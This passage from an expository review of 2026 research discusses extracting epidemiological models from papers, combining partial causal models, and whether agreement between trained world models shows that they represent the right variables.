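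The programme also produced a database, which Mohbe, Nanglo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Literature-based extraction of compartmental epidemiology models with MIRA*. Their software extracts equations from papers, has a language model convert them into symbolic form, and links each variable to a standard vocabulary, so that different names for the same group of people match. It recovered 559 models from 1,075 papers with full text.

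Mohbe and colleagues score the extraction by measuring how much two models overlap in their compartments and equation terms. The compartment score is the number of shared compartments divided by the number that appear in either model, so SIR and SIRD would score 3/4. The best extraction method had a median compartment score of 1 when compared with hand-made versions of 12 published models, so it usually found the right groups of people. The database does not yet record parameter values.

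Mohbe and colleagues also point out that key assumptions, which can include the time step, often do not appear in the equations. *Analyzing the impact of modeling choices and assumptions in compartmental epidemiological models*, by Kemeny, Özmen and colleagues, compares models built from equations with models that simulate individuals, and examines how choices such as temporal resolution affect the outputs. Comparing different types of model is valuable here because all basic compartmental models treat everyone in a compartment as identical. A database of 559 such models could all share this assumption without providing any evidence for it.

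### Fitting partial models into one

*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) extends causal abstraction to models that overlap only in part and use different levels of detail. In its example, one model relates human hunting to deer, squirrels and berry bushes, and another relates wolves and eagles to red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. A coarse model has four variables: humans, predators, deer and squirrels. Each detailed model maps into the part of the coarse model that it covers. The mapping adds wolves and eagles together as "predators" and the two kinds of deer as "deer".

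The consistency test is the one for causal abstraction, and the error is the largest difference between the two models across the variables they share. If wolves eat deer and eagles eat squirrels, "add ten predators" is as ambiguous as "raise total cholesterol" because its effect depends on which predators are added, and the error reflects this ambiguity.

More than one whole model can be consistent with every partial model. In the example, no partial model relates humans to predators, so several coarse models that relate the two differently could pass. Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the answer becomes unique if each causal link and each hidden common cause is constrained by at least one partial model. An auditor can use this condition to list the links that nobody has tested. If a robot's mop and brakes came from different teams, the list could easily include the link between mopping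 and stopping distance.

Combining the data did improve estimates of what both models covered. In a simulation, Schooltink and Zennaro estimated the joint distribution of deer and squirrels. The error, measured as KL divergence (0 is perfect), was 0.34 and 0.77 with the two separate data sets and 0.22 with the merged one.

### Trained models with similar geometry

Networks trained in different ways often develop similar internal states. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, proposes that such networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, agreement between trained world models might be evidence that their variables are the right ones.

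Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested for such convergence in DINO-WM, a design that predicts future image features without reconstructing the images. They kept the predictor's design fixed and gave it features from different frozen image encoders. Of these encoders, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE are transformers trained for different purposes, and ResNet is an older convolutional network. The five simulated tasks included steering through a maze and moving a rope.

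Their measure finds, for each situation i, the k situations whose internal states lie closest to it in model A and in model B, and takes the overlap:

similarity = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If seven of ten neighbours match on average, the similarity is 0.7. During training, the SigLIP and MAE predictors became more similar to a DINOv2 predictor that planned well, while the ResNet predictor stayed dissimilar to it. The encoders were already somewhat similar, which doesn't explain the result because similarity usually fell when the features first passed through a barely trained predictor, then often rose again with training. It did not keep rising over longer training.

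Li and colleagues attribute the ResNet gap to architecture, but a difference in competence could also explain it. On a task with a wall, the ResNet model succeeded in only 30% of trials, compared with 90% for DINOv2.

They also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, and trained only small adapter networks to translate between the parts. The table shows how often planning succeeded.

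| First half | Second half | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The maze results are good evidence that the halves are compatible, though stitching in an untrained half would show how much of the success comes from the adapters. On the wall task, intact DINOv2 and SigLIP models succeeded in 90% and 86% of trials, so even the best combination performed about a quarter worse than the intact models. Li and colleagues also report a "retention" score, which makes the loss look smaller because it divides the combination's success rate by the product of the two original rates. On that scale, two models that each succeed half the time would score a perfect 1 if their combination succeeded a quarter of the time.

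The failures may be more useful for inspection. MAE works as the second half on the wall task but not as the first. Li and colleagues suggest that an adapter cannot supply task information that the first half lacks. An auditor who finds such an asymmetry has reason to look for a variable that one model keeps and the other drops.

### When models agree and are all wrong

Similar geometry would be evidence of truth only if a shared error were unlikely. The original argument for the Platonic hypothesis makes it unlikely by assuming an idealised world in which every observation is a bijective function of the underlying event, so different events always produce different observations. A camera that cannot distinguish a wet floor from a dry one breaks that assumption, and every model trained on its images could make the same error of representing both floors as one state.

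*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes instead that models converge because they face overlapping demands. A bat's and a bee's representations of the world share some structure where their ways of life overlap, and differ elsewhere. On this view, the robot's models would share a variable for wetness only if their training tasks rewarded keeping it.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures based on correlation cannot determine what a representation is about. Such measures can therefore show that two models share a variable without showing what it means. For example, if every wet floor in the training images is shiny, two models can match perfectly on a feature that responds to shine rather than wetness, and both will miss a wet carpet.

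Adding more models helps only against independent errors. Suppose each of five models has a 30% chance of missing wetness. If the errors are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But if all five learned from the same month of recordings, there is a 21% chance that the month had no wet day, in which case adding more models trained on those recordings would not help. Li and colleagues varied the encoders but trained them on the same environments, so their study cannot rule out a shared omission. Disagreement, like that among the AI-written models of one game, is more informative than agreement because it gives an auditor something specific to investigate.

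Researchers could test the inference by training several models on recordings with every wet day removed and several more on complete recordings, then measuring similarity within each group. If similarity is as high among the models trained without wet days as among the others, a high score does not indicate whether wetness is missing. An auditor can make agreement stronger evidence by varying the sources of error, for example with recordings from other seasons, a different sensor, or a model written by someone who knows the floor firsthand.
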